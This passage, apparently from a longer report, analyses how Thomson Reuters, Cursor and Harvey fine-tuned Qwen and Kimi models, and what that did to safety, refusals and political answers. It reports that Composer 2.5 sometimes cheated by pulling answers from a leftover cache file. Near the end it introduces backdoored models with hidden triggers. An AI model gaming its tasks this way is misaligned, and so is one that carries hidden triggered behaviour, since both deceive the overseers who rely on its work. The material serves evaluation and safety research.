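These controls show what changed, but not whether the medical content caused it. Testing that requires training the same parent on non-medical data with the same number of examples, response lengths and training settings. This control matters because Qi and colleagues found that ordinary instructions with no medical content also weakened refusals. A few repeated runs with different random seeds would show how much the scores vary by chance. The medical comparisons above can't include either step because they use finished public models. A firm that trains its own derivative can do both, since it has the parent, the data and the settings.

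## The Thomson legal model and its Qwen3.5 parent

In August 2026 Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw and the Reuters news agency, launched a language model for legal, tax and news work. The larger version, Thomson-1.0-Large, began as Qwen3.5-397B, an Alibaba model that had already gone through instruction and preference tuning. The smaller version began as the newer Qwen3.6-35B. The company's technical report, *Thomson*, gives scores for the parent, an intermediate checkpoint and the finished model on the same tests. The medical comparisons above had no intermediate checkpoints, so changes couldn't be linked to a particular training stage.

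Thomson Reuters ran most of the tests itself. It says the final training run cost under $450,000 and total development cost about $40 million.

### Whether Thomson descends from Snowdon

The intermediate checkpoint is Snowdon-1.0-Large, a version of Qwen3.5 that a joint lab of Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London retrained to give different answers on political topics. Its scores belong between the other two only if Thomson started from it. The technical report's account of training compute lists Snowdon as the stage "prior to Thomson-1.0-Large", and its pipeline diagram shows the realigned model going into the next stage. *How we built Thomson*, by Kardos-Nyheim (2026), a senior director of the company's research group, also states that Thomson's base model is Snowdon. Thomson therefore descends from Qwen3.5 through Snowdon, although the technical report often calls Qwen3.5 Thomson's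 base model.

Outsiders can't confirm this from the weights. *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the large Thomson model's weights are proprietary. Snowdon is available under a permissive licence in the Thomson Reuters–Imperial Frontier AI Research Lab's *Snowdon1.0-Large* repository, but its model card is blank. Anyone can therefore compute the difference between Snowdon's weights and Qwen's, but only the company can compare the large Thomson model with Snowdon in this way. The small Thomson model is easier to check, because its weights are open for academic and non-commercial use and the model card for Thomson Reuters' *Thomson-1.0-Small* gives Qwen3.6-35B as its origin.

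The press release mentioned "a strong open-source foundation" but did not name Qwen, according to The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base*.

### How the developers watched for forgetting

The developers tracked each stage with CapTrack, a set of tests from the same company. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, define forgetting as any systematic change that makes a model worse to use, which covers much more than lost facts. They sort 28 existing benchmarks into three groups. The first tests what a model can do when prompted well, such as reasoning or answering in other languages. The second tests what it does by default, such as how readily it refuses and how long its answers are. The third tests how reliably it follows formats, uses tools and keeps track of a conversation. Each score counts relative to the parent's:

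$$\text{drift}=\frac{s_{\text{derivative}}}{s_{\text{parent}}}-1$$

Drift is the change as a percentage of the parent's score, so a fall from 50 to 45 is a drift of −10%. This puts very different tests on one scale, but it makes a small change look large when the parent's score is low.

Thede and colleagues trained seven instruct models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on legal or medical data. Under matched training conditions, the average drift was −12.7% after SFT and −2.7% after DPO. Some of the damage did not show up on familiar benchmarks. An 80-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on legal data gained slightly on a knowledge test and on IFEval, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%.

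They also ran a control that the medical comparisons lacked, training the same medium-sized models on equal amounts of general instruction data. The general data caused about as much forgetting overall as the legal data and weakened refusals of unsafe requests more. The legal content itself is therefore probably not the main cause of these losses.

These results led Thomson's developers to leave out a separate SFT stage. During development, they ran CapTrack on only 10–15% of each benchmark's examples, and they kept a different set of tests for the final evaluation. The two sets overlap somewhat. For example, FollowBench, which tests following several constraints at once, uses the same examples in both.

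### Changing the parent's political answers

In the first stage, the developers tried to replace the parent's answers on contested political and historical topics, particularly where a government has an official position. Their standard was the Public AI Constitution, an openly drafted statement of how an AI model should behave. They made a small edit to the weights, then ran one pass of DPO. In some of the DPO pairs, the preferred answer was an expert correction of the model's own answer. In others, three open-source models rewrote the answer, and a judging model discarded rewrites that refused or dodged the question.

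The developers measured the effect with Perspective Bench, a set of questions about geopolitical disputes. Five language models judge the political lean of each answer, and the results are combined into a score from 0 to 100. Snowdon scored roughly 75 points higher than Qwen when both answered without reasoning first. Its average on CapTrack's ability tests stayed within a point of Qwen's, and its refusal rate for unsafe requests fell by 0.8 percentage points. The stage took about 210 GPU-hours, a tiny fraction of what the later stages needed.

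The correction did little damage on these three measures, but the developers had also used them to choose the final checkpoint. Broader tests, described below, found much more damage.

### Continued pretraining on a tuned model

The developers then trained the model on next-token prediction over 200 billion tokens, which DatologyAI, a data company, helped select from a corpus of more than 19 trillion. Roughly a third were the developers' own documents, a third were rewritten versions of such documents, and a third were general text, code and mathematics for replay, which the developers call rehearsal. One rewrite turns a dense court opinion on prison transfers into a case study with headings, an analysis, and questions with answers. The rewritten text is closer to what a tuned model already produces, so training on it should disturb the model less.

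The quality of the replay data also mattered. In trials on smaller models, replacing a public replay mix with DatologyAI's own could raise coding scores by an average of 5.4 points.

Replay alone didn't prevent the damage, so the developers averaged the resulting model with the checkpoint from before this stage. As in the drilling study, but on a far larger scale, the merged model keeps only a fraction $\lambda$ of the change. They tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1, several learning rates, and between 20 and 200 billion tokens, then gave each merged model the same later training. Training hard and keeping a small share of the change worked best. Gentler training, whether with LoRA, a lower learning rate or fewer tokens, protected general ability but taught the model less about law. After the later stages, none of the gently trained models did better on law or general ability than a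 model that had skipped continued pretraining.

Thede and colleagues had found a less favourable trade-off. When they merged models after SFT, every reduction in forgetting came with some loss of legal performance. The results are compatible because the Thomson experiment used raw and rewritten text, and later training could repair the merged model. However, the Thomson comparison uses standardised scores, so readers can tell which recipe did better but not by how many points on any test.

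### Two rounds of DPO and two of reinforcement learning

The first round of DPO had to both repair what realignment and continued pretraining had weakened and teach legal skills. For the repair, several open-weight models answered questions on mathematics, science, safety and other languages, a judge from a different model family ranked the answers, and the top one became the preferred answer. For the legal skills, a model wrote questions from the company's documents, and the judge could consult the source document when comparing answers.

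The developers also added an SFT term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w)$$

Ordinary DPO rewards only the gap between the two answers, so training can make the preferred answer less likely as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. The extra term counteracts this by training the model to reproduce the preferred answer $y_w$. Its weight $\alpha$ was high for questions with one correct answer and low or zero for matters like style and refusals, where many answers are acceptable.

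The best mix of data depended on the parent model. The developers searched for a mix on the 35-billion-parameter model because trials took less compute, but the winning mix did worse on the 397-billion-parameter model than one they had chosen by hand. They had to continue the search on the larger model.

After this round, the model's CapTrack scores were up 9.1% in multilingual tasks and 5.1% in reasoning, but down 2.9% in coding and 3.3% in writing. The "safety and values" score rose by 4.5%, but that category includes two tests of common sense, so the rise isn't clear evidence of stronger refusals.

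The second round of training covered legal and news research with search tools. Given a research task and a full set of tools, Qwen3.5 answered without searching in 81.4% of first turns, and these answers typically cited seven invented web addresses. After the first round of DPO, the rate for the model in training was 14.0%. The second round trained directly on the remaining cases, using pairs in which a response that searched was preferred to one that didn't. Other pairs came from running several models, including GLM-5 from another Chinese developer, at the same point in a task, so Thomson's preferences come partly from other models even though its weights descend from Qwen.

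Reinforcement learning also had two stages. The first covered legal questions, safety, instruction following and citations, and the second covered complete legal research tasks. Some of the rewards in the first stage again targeted political answers, using disputes from over 100 countries. On Turkey's withdrawal from the Istanbul Convention, for instance, the model lost reward if it refused because the topic was sensitive or if it used inflammatory language. Like Olmo 3's developers, the Thomson team dropped the penalty for moving away from a reference model.

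### Scores for the three checkpoints

All three models reasoned before answering in these tests, and higher scores are better.

| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Snowdon-1.0-Large | Thomson-1.0-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 |
| Adversarial testing | 95.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 |
| Legal average | 73.3 | 72.7 | 78.4 |
| Factuality | 76.2 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
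| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 |

The neutrality score appears to come from Perspective Bench. If so, realignment raises the score by 34 points with reasoning on and by roughly 75 with it off, so the size of the parent's bias depends heavily on that setting. It also depends on the judges and the constitution, and someone with a different idea of neutrality could rank the models differently.

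A developer's nationality does not reliably predict this score. Among Chinese models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 33.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 31.3, but GLM-5.2 scored 91.0, higher than Claude Opus 4.8 at 82.8. Scores also vary within the Qwen family. Qwen3.6-35B scored 78.5, which is 27 points above Thomson-1.0-Large's parent.

The legal average covers ten groups of tests, and Thomson beat its parent in every one. The largest gain was on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, a set of longer legal tasks, where the score rose from 70.6 to 85.7. These results are good evidence that the training as a whole improved legal work. The company's blind study, in which legal experts preferred Thomson to five rival systems, is weaker evidence about the training because it didn't include Qwen and only Thomson had access to the legal databases.

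### What realignment did to safety

Adversarial testing used 11,167 fixed prompts, and GLM-5.2 judged whether each response was acceptable. Qwen failed about 450 of them, Snowdon about 2,360 and Thomson about 740. The percentages of acceptable responses by category show where the losses were:

| Category | Cases | Qwen3.5 | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable information | 2,700 | 94.7 | 65.2 | 89.8 |
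| Professional boundaries | 1,200 | 99.8 | 93.2 | 98.9 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | 1,077 | 99.0 | 93.1 | 96.0 |
| Privacy | 1,100 | 99.0 | 92.4 | 99.0 |
| Political viewpoints | 450 | 97.8 | 72.4 | 93.8 |
| Harmful content | 4,190 | 93.4 | 74.8 | 91.2 |
| Avoiding needless refusals | 450 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.3 |

The result in the political row is surprising because realignment was supposed to improve this kind of answer. The realignment data may have favoured answers that engaged with a question over those that avoided it. That would help on a test of balanced answers and hurt on one where the safest response is to decline to take a side. It could also have made Snowdon more willing to answer harmful requests. The weight edit may have contributed too, and the scores can't separate its effect from that of the realignment data.

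The company's technology chief, Joel Hron, said the work on Snowdon had made it "ethically and politically de-biased and safe to use", according to The Next Web. On this test, Snowdon was much less safe than the model it came from. CapTrack had shown a drop of only 0.8 points in refusals, but it uses a much smaller set of unsafe prompts. The developers also ran CapTrack without reasoning, but that doesn't explain the difference, because Snowdon did just as badly on the adversarial prompts without reasoning.

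Later training repaired most of the damage. The developers generated their political training prompts with the same software as the adversarial test, so some of the recovery could come from familiarity, although the prompts were different. The test also leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, and nobody checked GLM-5.2's judgements against people's.

Robustness, which combines two legal tests, recovered less. In one test, a user tells the model to write an argument that relies on an overruled precedent, and the model should decline. In the other, a question lacks a necessary fact, such as the jurisdiction, and the model should notice. Scores on the missing-fact test were 52.7 for Qwen, 51.1 for Snowdon and 57.9 for Thomson. If the two tests count equally toward robustness, the scores on the overruled-precedent test were about 81, 33 and 63. Thomson would then be considerably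 more willing than Qwen to argue from overruled precedents.

The company's combined score for safety and values, an average of three components, rose from 71.4 for Qwen to 83.6 for Thomson. Two of the components fell, but the gain in neutrality outweighed both declines.

### Whether only coding got worse

According to *Thomson*, coding is "the only domain showing mild forgetting relative to the base model", but the table shows drops of 4.0 points in coding, 2.5 in factuality and 6.4 in robustness.

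The drop in coding performance may be mostly due to chance. Of the two benchmarks it is based on, SWE-bench Pro hardly changed, and Terminal-Bench fell from 54.0 to 48.3, a difference of about five tasks out of 89.

The factuality score combines short factual questions with two tests that supply documents. Thomson matched its parent on the factual questions and came within 0.2 points of it on the test with contradictory documents. The loss must therefore come from the other test, where the documents don't contain the answer and the correct response is to say so. The score on that test fell by roughly 8 to 10 points, depending on how the developers weighted the parts. For a tool that answers questions from case files, that would matter more than a small loss in coding.

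Other figures in the same report make the drop in factuality less certain. In a later chapter on using extra computing at answer time, Qwen's factuality score works out to 71.6, compared with 76.2 in the main table, while Thomson's score is the same in both places. If 71.6 is the baseline, factuality improved. The two Qwen scores differ by 4.6 points, which is more than most of the changes in dispute, so repeated runs would be needed to settle the question.

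Some of the apparent gains are doubtful for similar reasons. The developers emphasise that training improved skills they hadn't targeted, and the average of nine general categories rose from 73.5 to 76.7. But most of that rise comes from the long-document category, and without it the average gain is 0.9 points. The long-document score jumped by nearly 22 points during the brief political realignment, which can hardly have taught the model to read long documents. More likely, the format or length of the parent's answers had lowered its score.

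Kardos-Nyheim cites Thomson's instruction-following score of 91.4, compared with 85.6 for its parent, as the clearest evidence that specialisation didn't narrow the model. On IFEval alone, however, Thomson scored slightly lower than its parent (89.9 compared with 91.4). The improvement came from FollowBench, whose examples the developers had watched throughout training.

The company's main selling point is citations that hold up when checked. In legal research tasks, cited sources supported a 0.83 share of Thomson's claims, which Kardos-Nyheim contrasts with 0.65 and 0.68 for two leading models that searched the open web. But Qwen3.5 scored 0.85 with the same legal tools as Thomson, so the advantage in citations seems to come from the databases. Realignment lowered the score to 0.71, and the later stages raised it to 0.83. At launch, Thomson Reuters argued that its training produced gains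 that access to content alone could not. That is true of completeness, which rose from 0.82 to 0.87 in law and from 0.63 to 0.75 in tax.

### The smaller model

Thomson-1.0-Small went through the same stages except for the second round of DPO, and the side effects were much milder.

| Test | Qwen3.6-35B | Snowdon-1.1-Small | Thomson-1.0-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | 78.5 | 91.5 | 98.5 |
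| Adversarial testing | 89.2 | 87.7 | 89.1 |
| Robustness | 48.7 | 47.3 | 56.3 |
| Legal average | 72.7 | 72.4 | 75.2 |
| Factuality | 58.8 | 59.3 | 61.1 |
| Coding | 39.8 | 35.6 | 37.4 |

Realignment lowered this model's adversarial testing score by only 1.5 points, compared with 17 for the large one. Robustness and factuality ended above the parent's level. The coding score fell for this model too, and the multilingual score dropped from 73.1 to 71.9.

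The smaller parent was already more neutral, so realignment had less to change, which could explain the milder damage. But the two parents also differ in size and generation, and the two Snowdon models have different version numbers. Still, the comparison shows that a procedure that was safe on one Qwen model may not be safe on another.

### Independence from the parent

Thomson Reuters presents the project as a route to "sovereignty", meaning an organisation's ability to build, run and govern its AI independently. Its list of what this approach can achieve includes a limit, "No control over data used to train open-weight model". The company can choose the documents it adds and the constitution it trains towards, but it can't inspect or change the training data Alibaba used.

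The developers argue that Thomson's dependence on Qwen3.5 matters less over time because each new generation can start from the previous Thomson checkpoint. After a few rounds, they consider the dependence "increasingly tenuous and of little relevance". They acknowledge research suggesting that some properties from pretraining resist later change, but reply that open-weight developers have little reason to make harmless properties hard to remove.

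The company's practice so far doesn't quite match this argument. Kardos-Nyheim writes that the team has changed Thomson's root model many times and will keep doing so as better open-weight models appear. Hron told Business Insider that nothing necessarily ties the company to Qwen. Switching parents avoids reliance on one supplier, and the company keeps its own data and methods. But each switch also brings in new weights with an unknown history, so the process that was supposed to dilute the dependence over successive generations has to start over.

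Even without a switch, the number of generations may not help much, because weights can carry a property forward without anyone testing for it. After $n$ generations the weights are

$$\theta_n=\theta_0+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\Delta_i$$

where $\theta_0$ is the original Qwen model, $\Delta_i$ is the change learned in generation $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the share that survives merging. Nothing in this sum makes $\theta_0$ shrink. An inherited behaviour weakens only if one of the changes happens to act against it, and training has little reason to do that if the behaviour never affects the answers it scores. Merging makes this more likely to be a problem, because it protects the parent's useful abilities by moving the weights back towards the parent, and it can't tell those abilities from the rest.

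Suppose continued pretraining would by chance halve some unnoticed habit, and the developers keep 30% of the weight change when they merge the models. If the effect is proportional, the merged model retains 85% of the habit, and about 61% would remain after three such generations. Real behaviour doesn't scale this neatly with the weights, and the DPO and reinforcement learning in each generation might remove more of the habit or none of it.

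The developers' point about incentives answers only part of this objection, since a property can persist by accident. The successful correction of political bias doesn't fully answer it either. The team changed the parent's political answers and invented citations because it had found those faults and built training data against them, but it can't target faults it hasn't found. The company keeps detailed records that trace each checkpoint to its datasets and training runs, but these records don't cover Qwen's development before the company downloaded it.

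None of this is evidence that Qwen3.5 contains anything harmful, and a firm that rents a closed model knows even less about how that model was trained. Researchers could test the objection on Thomson-1.0-Small, whose parent, Qwen3.6-35B, is also public. They would look for unusual behaviors in the parent on subjects that Thomson's training didn't target, then measure how many of them remain in Thomson-1.0-Small.

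## Harvey Tenet and Cursor Composer 2, built on Kimi models

Two other companies, Cursor and Harvey, built on Chinese open-weight models in 2026 but published much less than Thomson Reuters about what their training damaged. In March, Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, launched Composer 2, a coding model built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Later in the year, Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, launched Tenet, a legal model built on Moonshot's newer and larger Kimi K3.

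### Composer 2

Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for any one token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning much of the network consists of small parallel parts called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them.

The Cursor Research Team compared K2.5 with GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 before choosing it (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026). K2.5 answered the most factual coding questions correctly (83.2%), but DeepSeek was better at tracking a file through many edits and at predicting Cursor's private code. K2.5 also ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. The team ignored benchmarks of coding agents because reinforcement learning changes those abilities so much. None of the criteria the team lists concerns refusals or political answers.

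Training began with continued pretraining on mostly code, first in sequences of 32,000 tokens and then, more briefly, in sequences of 256,000. A short round of SFT on coding tasks followed. To test whether the continued pretraining helped, the team trained a smaller Qwen model with three different amounts of it, followed by the same SFT and reinforcement learning. Checkpoints that predicted code better later received higher rewards.

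The reinforcement learning updated all the weights and ran in simulations of real Cursor sessions. Cursor rewarded the model for code that was correct, concise and well engineered, with further rewards for style and communication. The team watched for odd habits and sometimes added rewards to correct them. For example, the model began leaving long stretches of reasoning in code comments. Unlike the developers of Olmo 3 and Thomson, Cursor kept a divergence penalty.

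Composer's average score and its best score over several attempts both rose throughout the reinforcement learning run, so Cursor didn't see the narrowing that such training caused in several of the experiments described earlier.

### Tenet

Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes only reinforcement learning, with no continued pretraining or SFT before it. The training set contained about 1,750 simulated legal matters. Each had a short request like one a law-firm partner might write, a folder of client documents, and an expert rubric averaging 50 pass-or-fail criteria. The model searched the documents, drafted its work and saved the result, sometimes over more than 1,000 turns. Harvey used no customer data. According to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*, lawyers invented the disputes and case files.

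Another Moonshot model, Kimi 2.6, decided which criteria each attempt met. The reward had roughly this form:

$$r=a\cdot\frac{\text{criteria met}}{\text{all criteria}}+b\cdot(\text{legal issues solved})+c\cdot[\text{every criterion met}]$$

The last bracket is 1 for a perfect result and 0 otherwise. Harvey doesn't publish the weights $a$, $b$ and $c$. Another small term favoured concise work. The training method was group-sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), a relative of GRPO. Both compare each attempt with others at the same task, but GSPO adjusts the model's probabilities for a whole response at once.

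Harvey trained a rank-64 LoRA addition across the attention and expert matrices of K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Going by the dimensions on Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, a typical expert matrix is 3,584 by 3,072. Its LoRA addition holds $64\times(3{,}584+3{,}072)=425{,}984$ numbers, or 3.9% as many as the original matrix. K3 has roughly 250,000 expert matrices, so their additions hold over 100 billion numbers in total, more than many complete models.

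The rank therefore left plenty of room for change, and the amount of training was probably a tighter limit. Each training pass consisted of 150 updates, and each update used eight attempts at each of eight tasks.

### How much of the gain came from training

Both companies report scores for the parent, but not always under the same test conditions. An agent's score depends partly on its harness, the software that gives the model its tools, files and instructions. The table separates scores other organisations published for the parent from scores the fine-tuner obtained itself. Some of the exact figures for Tenet come from Fireworks AI, which provided the training platform.

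| Test | Parent, published elsewhere | Parent, fine-tuner's own run | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kimi K3 and Tenet* | | | |
| Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) | 10.8 | – | 19.7 |
| LAB Contracts | – | 9.3 | 11.3 |
| APEX Agents, corporate law | 58.8 | 67.5 | 74.0 |
| Redline Bench, contract negotiation | 49.3 | – | 55.5 |
| *Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2* | | | |
| CursorBench | – | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.0 | 65.1 | 73.7 |
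| Terminal-Bench | 50.8 | 47.3 | 61.7 |

More than half of the 15-point APEX gain that Fireworks AI presents, from 58.8 to 74.0, came from Harvey's harness. K3 scored 67.5 in that harness without fine-tuning.

For Composer, the choice of baseline has the opposite effect. K2.5 did worse in Cursor's harness than in Moonshot's own tests, so Composer's gain on SWE-bench Multilingual is 8.6 points over Cursor's K2.5 score but only 0.7 over Moonshot's. The 25-point gain on CursorBench is much too large to attribute to the choice of baseline, but Cursor built that benchmark from its own engineers' sessions and trained Composer in the same environment. Some of the gain probably comes from familiarity with Cursor's tools, which is useful to customers but isn't a general improvement in programming.

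The LAB score needs care for a different reason. It counts a task only if the model meets every criterion. If a model meets each of $n$ criteria with probability $q$, and the criteria are independent, it completes a share

$$P=q^{\,n}$$

of tasks. With 50 criteria, raising $q$ from 95.7% to 96.8% raises $P$ from 11% to 20%, so roughly one extra criterion in a hundred could account for the near-doubling that Harvey reports. Real criteria aren't independent, but K3's published pass rate for individual criteria, 94.6% in another organisation's run of the benchmark, is in the same region.

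This means that a slightly more lenient judge or a slightly better harness could produce a similar jump. The gain still isn't trivial, since a lawyer may have to redo a memo with one serious error. Harvey did its own run of Tenet, with an added tool for marking a task as finished, but took K3's LAB score from the testing company Vals, which uses its own infrastructure. Harvey found that Vals's scores closely track those from Harvey's method, but a run of K3 in exactly Tenet's set-up would have been better evidence.

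The contracts result is weaker still. That test has 50 held-out tasks, so a gain of two percentage points amounts to one task.

### What "Kimi K3 base" means

Harvey calls Tenet "a Kimi K3 base that we post-trained", which could mean a pretrained checkpoint or the tuned model that anyone can download. If it was the pretrained checkpoint, Tenet did not inherit Moonshot's preference tuning, and its refusals would depend mostly on Harvey's training. If it was the tuned model, Tenet started with Moonshot's refusals, tone and political answers, and training on legal tasks probably did little to change them on other subjects.

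Harvey almost certainly built Tenet on the tuned version of Kimi K3. It uses published scores for the ordinary Kimi K3 as its "base" scores, and it ran K3 as an agent in its own harness, which a model that only continues text would handle badly. Moonshot AI also says it trained K3 to work with compressed weights "from the SFT stage onward", so the compressed weights it released had been through at least SFT. A set of third-party notes, also titled *Kimi K3*, lists several reinforcement-learning and distillation steps after SFT.

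The collection page for an earlier generation, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* (2025), lists both a pretrained version (Base) and an Instruct version. The K3 model card mentions no pretrained version.

Harvey's word "post-trained" doesn't settle the matter, because people also use it for further training of an already tuned model. For example, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) calls Moonshot's October model a post-trained version of K3.

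Readers can't check whether Tenet started from the released K3 or from a pretrained checkpoint, because Harvey's announcement offers no download of the weights. With the weights, they could check fairly simply by subtracting the released K3's matrices from Tenet's. If Tenet started from the released K3, the differences should have rank 64 or less. If it started from a pretrained checkpoint, the differences would also include the changes from Moonshot's later training, and their rank would probably be far higher. Rounding could make the rank harder to measure, since K3 stores most of its weights in about four bits each. Harvey could answer the question much more easily by naming the exact repository and version it started from.

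The same ambiguity affects Composer. Cursor calls K2.5 its base model, but *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes a model that had already gone through SFT and reinforcement learning. When Cursor later announced Composer 2.5, it said that Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 use the same "open-source checkpoint". Cursor therefore seems to have run continued pretraining directly on a tuned model, as Thomson Reuters did. Jindal and colleagues found that this badly damaged instruction following in Llama 3. Cursor's later training may have repaired any such damage, but Cursor publishes no scores from before and after the pretraining stage that would show whether the damage occurred.

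### The judge as a second route from Moonshot

Tenet is built on one Moonshot model, and another, Kimi 2.6, graded its answers during training. Even if Harvey had started from an American model, Kimi 2.6's judgements would still have influenced which answers Tenet learned to give.

Human experts wrote the rubrics, which limits this influence. Checking whether a memo cites a particular clause takes little interpretation, but judging whether it adequately explains a risk takes much more. The bonus for a perfect result can also give a single verdict unusual weight. If an attempt meets 49 of 50 criteria and the last is borderline, a lenient verdict adds one fiftieth to the first term of the reward and earns the whole bonus.

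The way GSPO compares attempts can magnify small preferences too. In its usual form, an attempt with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is its standard deviation. The advantage determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the attempt. Suppose four attempts score 0.2 and four score 0.9. Their advantages are −1 and +1. If the scores are instead 0.90 and 0.92, the advantages are still −1 and +1. When eight memos are equally sound and the judge slightly prefers one style, that preference can have as much effect on the update as a real difference in legal quality.

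Harvey has Kimi 2.6 judge near-tied groups again. This reduces random error but would not remove a consistent preference in the judge. Cursor omitted the division by $s$ because it found that dividing gave small differences in behaviour far too much weight when all the attempts were equally correct.

A judge from the same developer may also share the model's blind spots. If K3 and Kimi 2.6 both accept the same weak argument, the reward won't correct it unless the rubric covers it. In one round of Thomson's training, the developers reduced this risk by using a judge from a different family than the models whose answers it ranked.

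Some evidence suggests that Tenet learned more than Kimi's preferences. It scored 6.5 points above K3 in the same harness on the APEX Agents tasks, which a Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded. But those tasks measure legal work, so we can't tell from them whether Tenet also picked up Kimi's preferences in tone or on politically sensitive subjects.

A direct test would be to save the training attempts, have judges from several developers regrade them, and count how often the ranking within a group changes. Harvey compared candidate judges with stronger models before choosing Kimi 2.6 for its quality and efficiency, but it doesn't say how often they agreed. Cursor's report doesn't explain who or what scored Composer's style and communication.

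Harvey's product may include models other than Tenet that are built on another developer's model. Harvey separately trained versions of GLM-5.2 for due diligence and for extracting data from documents, and a Qwen3.8 model to learn from a firm's past work. Harvey says Tenet can pass tasks to such models, and even a customer who knew everything about Kimi K3 would know little about them.

### Refusals, political answers and hidden behaviour

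Neither company reports a before-and-after test of refusals, political bias or hidden behaviour. Harvey checks for lost legal knowledge and finds that Tenet maintained its performance on several established benchmarks. Cursor has internal tests of how Composer handles ambiguous requests, interruptions, and questions where it shouldn't edit any code, but reports no scores for them in its results section.

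Cursor's benchmark table mentions refusals only in a note that OpenAI's safety filters had refused a few tasks, which counted as failures. Moonshot's model card for K3 similarly counts the refusals of competing models on a coding test. In both cases refusals lower a competitor's score, and neither document reports how often the company's own model refuses harmful requests.

Qi and colleagues showed that ordinary instruction data can weaken refusals. Composer's SFT and reinforcement learning presumably rewarded completing tasks almost every time, so its refusals may have weakened too. Tenet had no separate SFT stage, and Thede and colleagues saw much less forgetting after DPO than after SFT, so Tenet may have stayed closer to its parent. These are guesses by analogy, since none of the earlier experiments involved models of this size or months of training on agent tasks.

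Political answers are a more specific concern, because Kimi K3 scored only 33.5 out of 100 on Thomson Reuters' neutrality test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, but 7% when asked in English. A firm that tested only in English could miss most of the problem. The bias might never matter in an ordinary English contract, but it could affect a memo on sanctions or Taiwan's status.

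Government testing of K3 itself has been narrower. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well behind the leading models at cyberattacks, though its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting them. The assessment did not cover political bias or hidden behaviour.

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) covers more topics, including honesty, refusals and resistance to jailbreaks. It compares K3 on Moonshot's service, where a filter also screens requests, with the released weights on another company's service without that filter. This matters to fine-tuners because the filter doesn't come with the downloaded weights. But reasoning was on only in the first set-up, so a difference in results wouldn't show what the filter alone does.

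Even a thorough audit of K3 would show only how the model behaves before fine-tuning. Outsiders can test Tenet and Composer only through the companies' products, where a changed answer could come from the harness or the system prompt instead of the training. Harvey and Cursor could test the models before and after fine-tuning under identical conditions.

Some faults also come from the fine-tuner's own training. Cursor found that Composer 2.5, which it trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, sometimes cheated. In one exercise, the model had to rebuild a deleted feature and recovered part of the answer from a leftover cache file. Cursor found such cases with monitoring tools but doesn't say how common they were. Testing K2.5 beforehand might not have revealed the cheating, since it appeared as Composer became more skilled.

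### How Cursor disclosed Composer's parent

Cursor's launch post, *Introducing Composer 2* (2026), attributed the improvement to "our first continued pretraining run" but did not say whose model the run had started from. Within hours, according to VentureBeat, a developer called Fynn routed Cursor's network traffic through a debugging tool and found that the model's internal name began with "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection for Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well. Fynn identified the base model from its name, without testing the model's answers or weights, so a less revealing name would have prevented the discovery.

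Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, confirmed the connection, and co-founder Aman Sanger said it had been a mistake to leave Kimi out of the launch post. On 20 March, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said the company was using K2.5 through Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Cursor named K2.5 in its technical report later that month, and Rush did so in the accompanying post, *A technical report on Composer 2*. Cursor added a mention of the report to the launch post, but in April the post still didn't name Kimi.

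eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes Robinson's estimate that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi model. This is a fair measure of how much work Cursor did, but a poor measure of what Composer inherited. Cursor spent its share on coding, and a habit that coding tasks never touch could survive a great deal of such training.

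Cursor named K2.5 in the launch post for Composer 2.5. Faisal (2026) reports in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* that the company has since told two US House committees it plans to explore phasing out Chinese models.

Harvey named Kimi K3 in its announcement of Tenet, and may also have to display the name in its product. Moonshot AI's licence for K3 requires a commercial product with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to show "Kimi K3" prominently to its users. Harvey's revenue is more than $350 million a year, or about $29 million a month. However, the licence exempts anyone who uses K3 through a "certified inference partner", and it doesn't specify whether Fireworks is one.

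## Hidden behaviour that survives clean fine-tuning

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, known as the trigger. It is harder to find than a weakened refusal, which shows up as soon as someone makes the right request. For example, a coding model with a backdoor might write sound programs except when a user's files contain one odd phrase. A fine-tuner who downloads the model will probably never type that phrase. They may hope that training on clean domain data removes the behaviour anyway, just as it can accidentally remove refusals.

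### Four outcomes of later training

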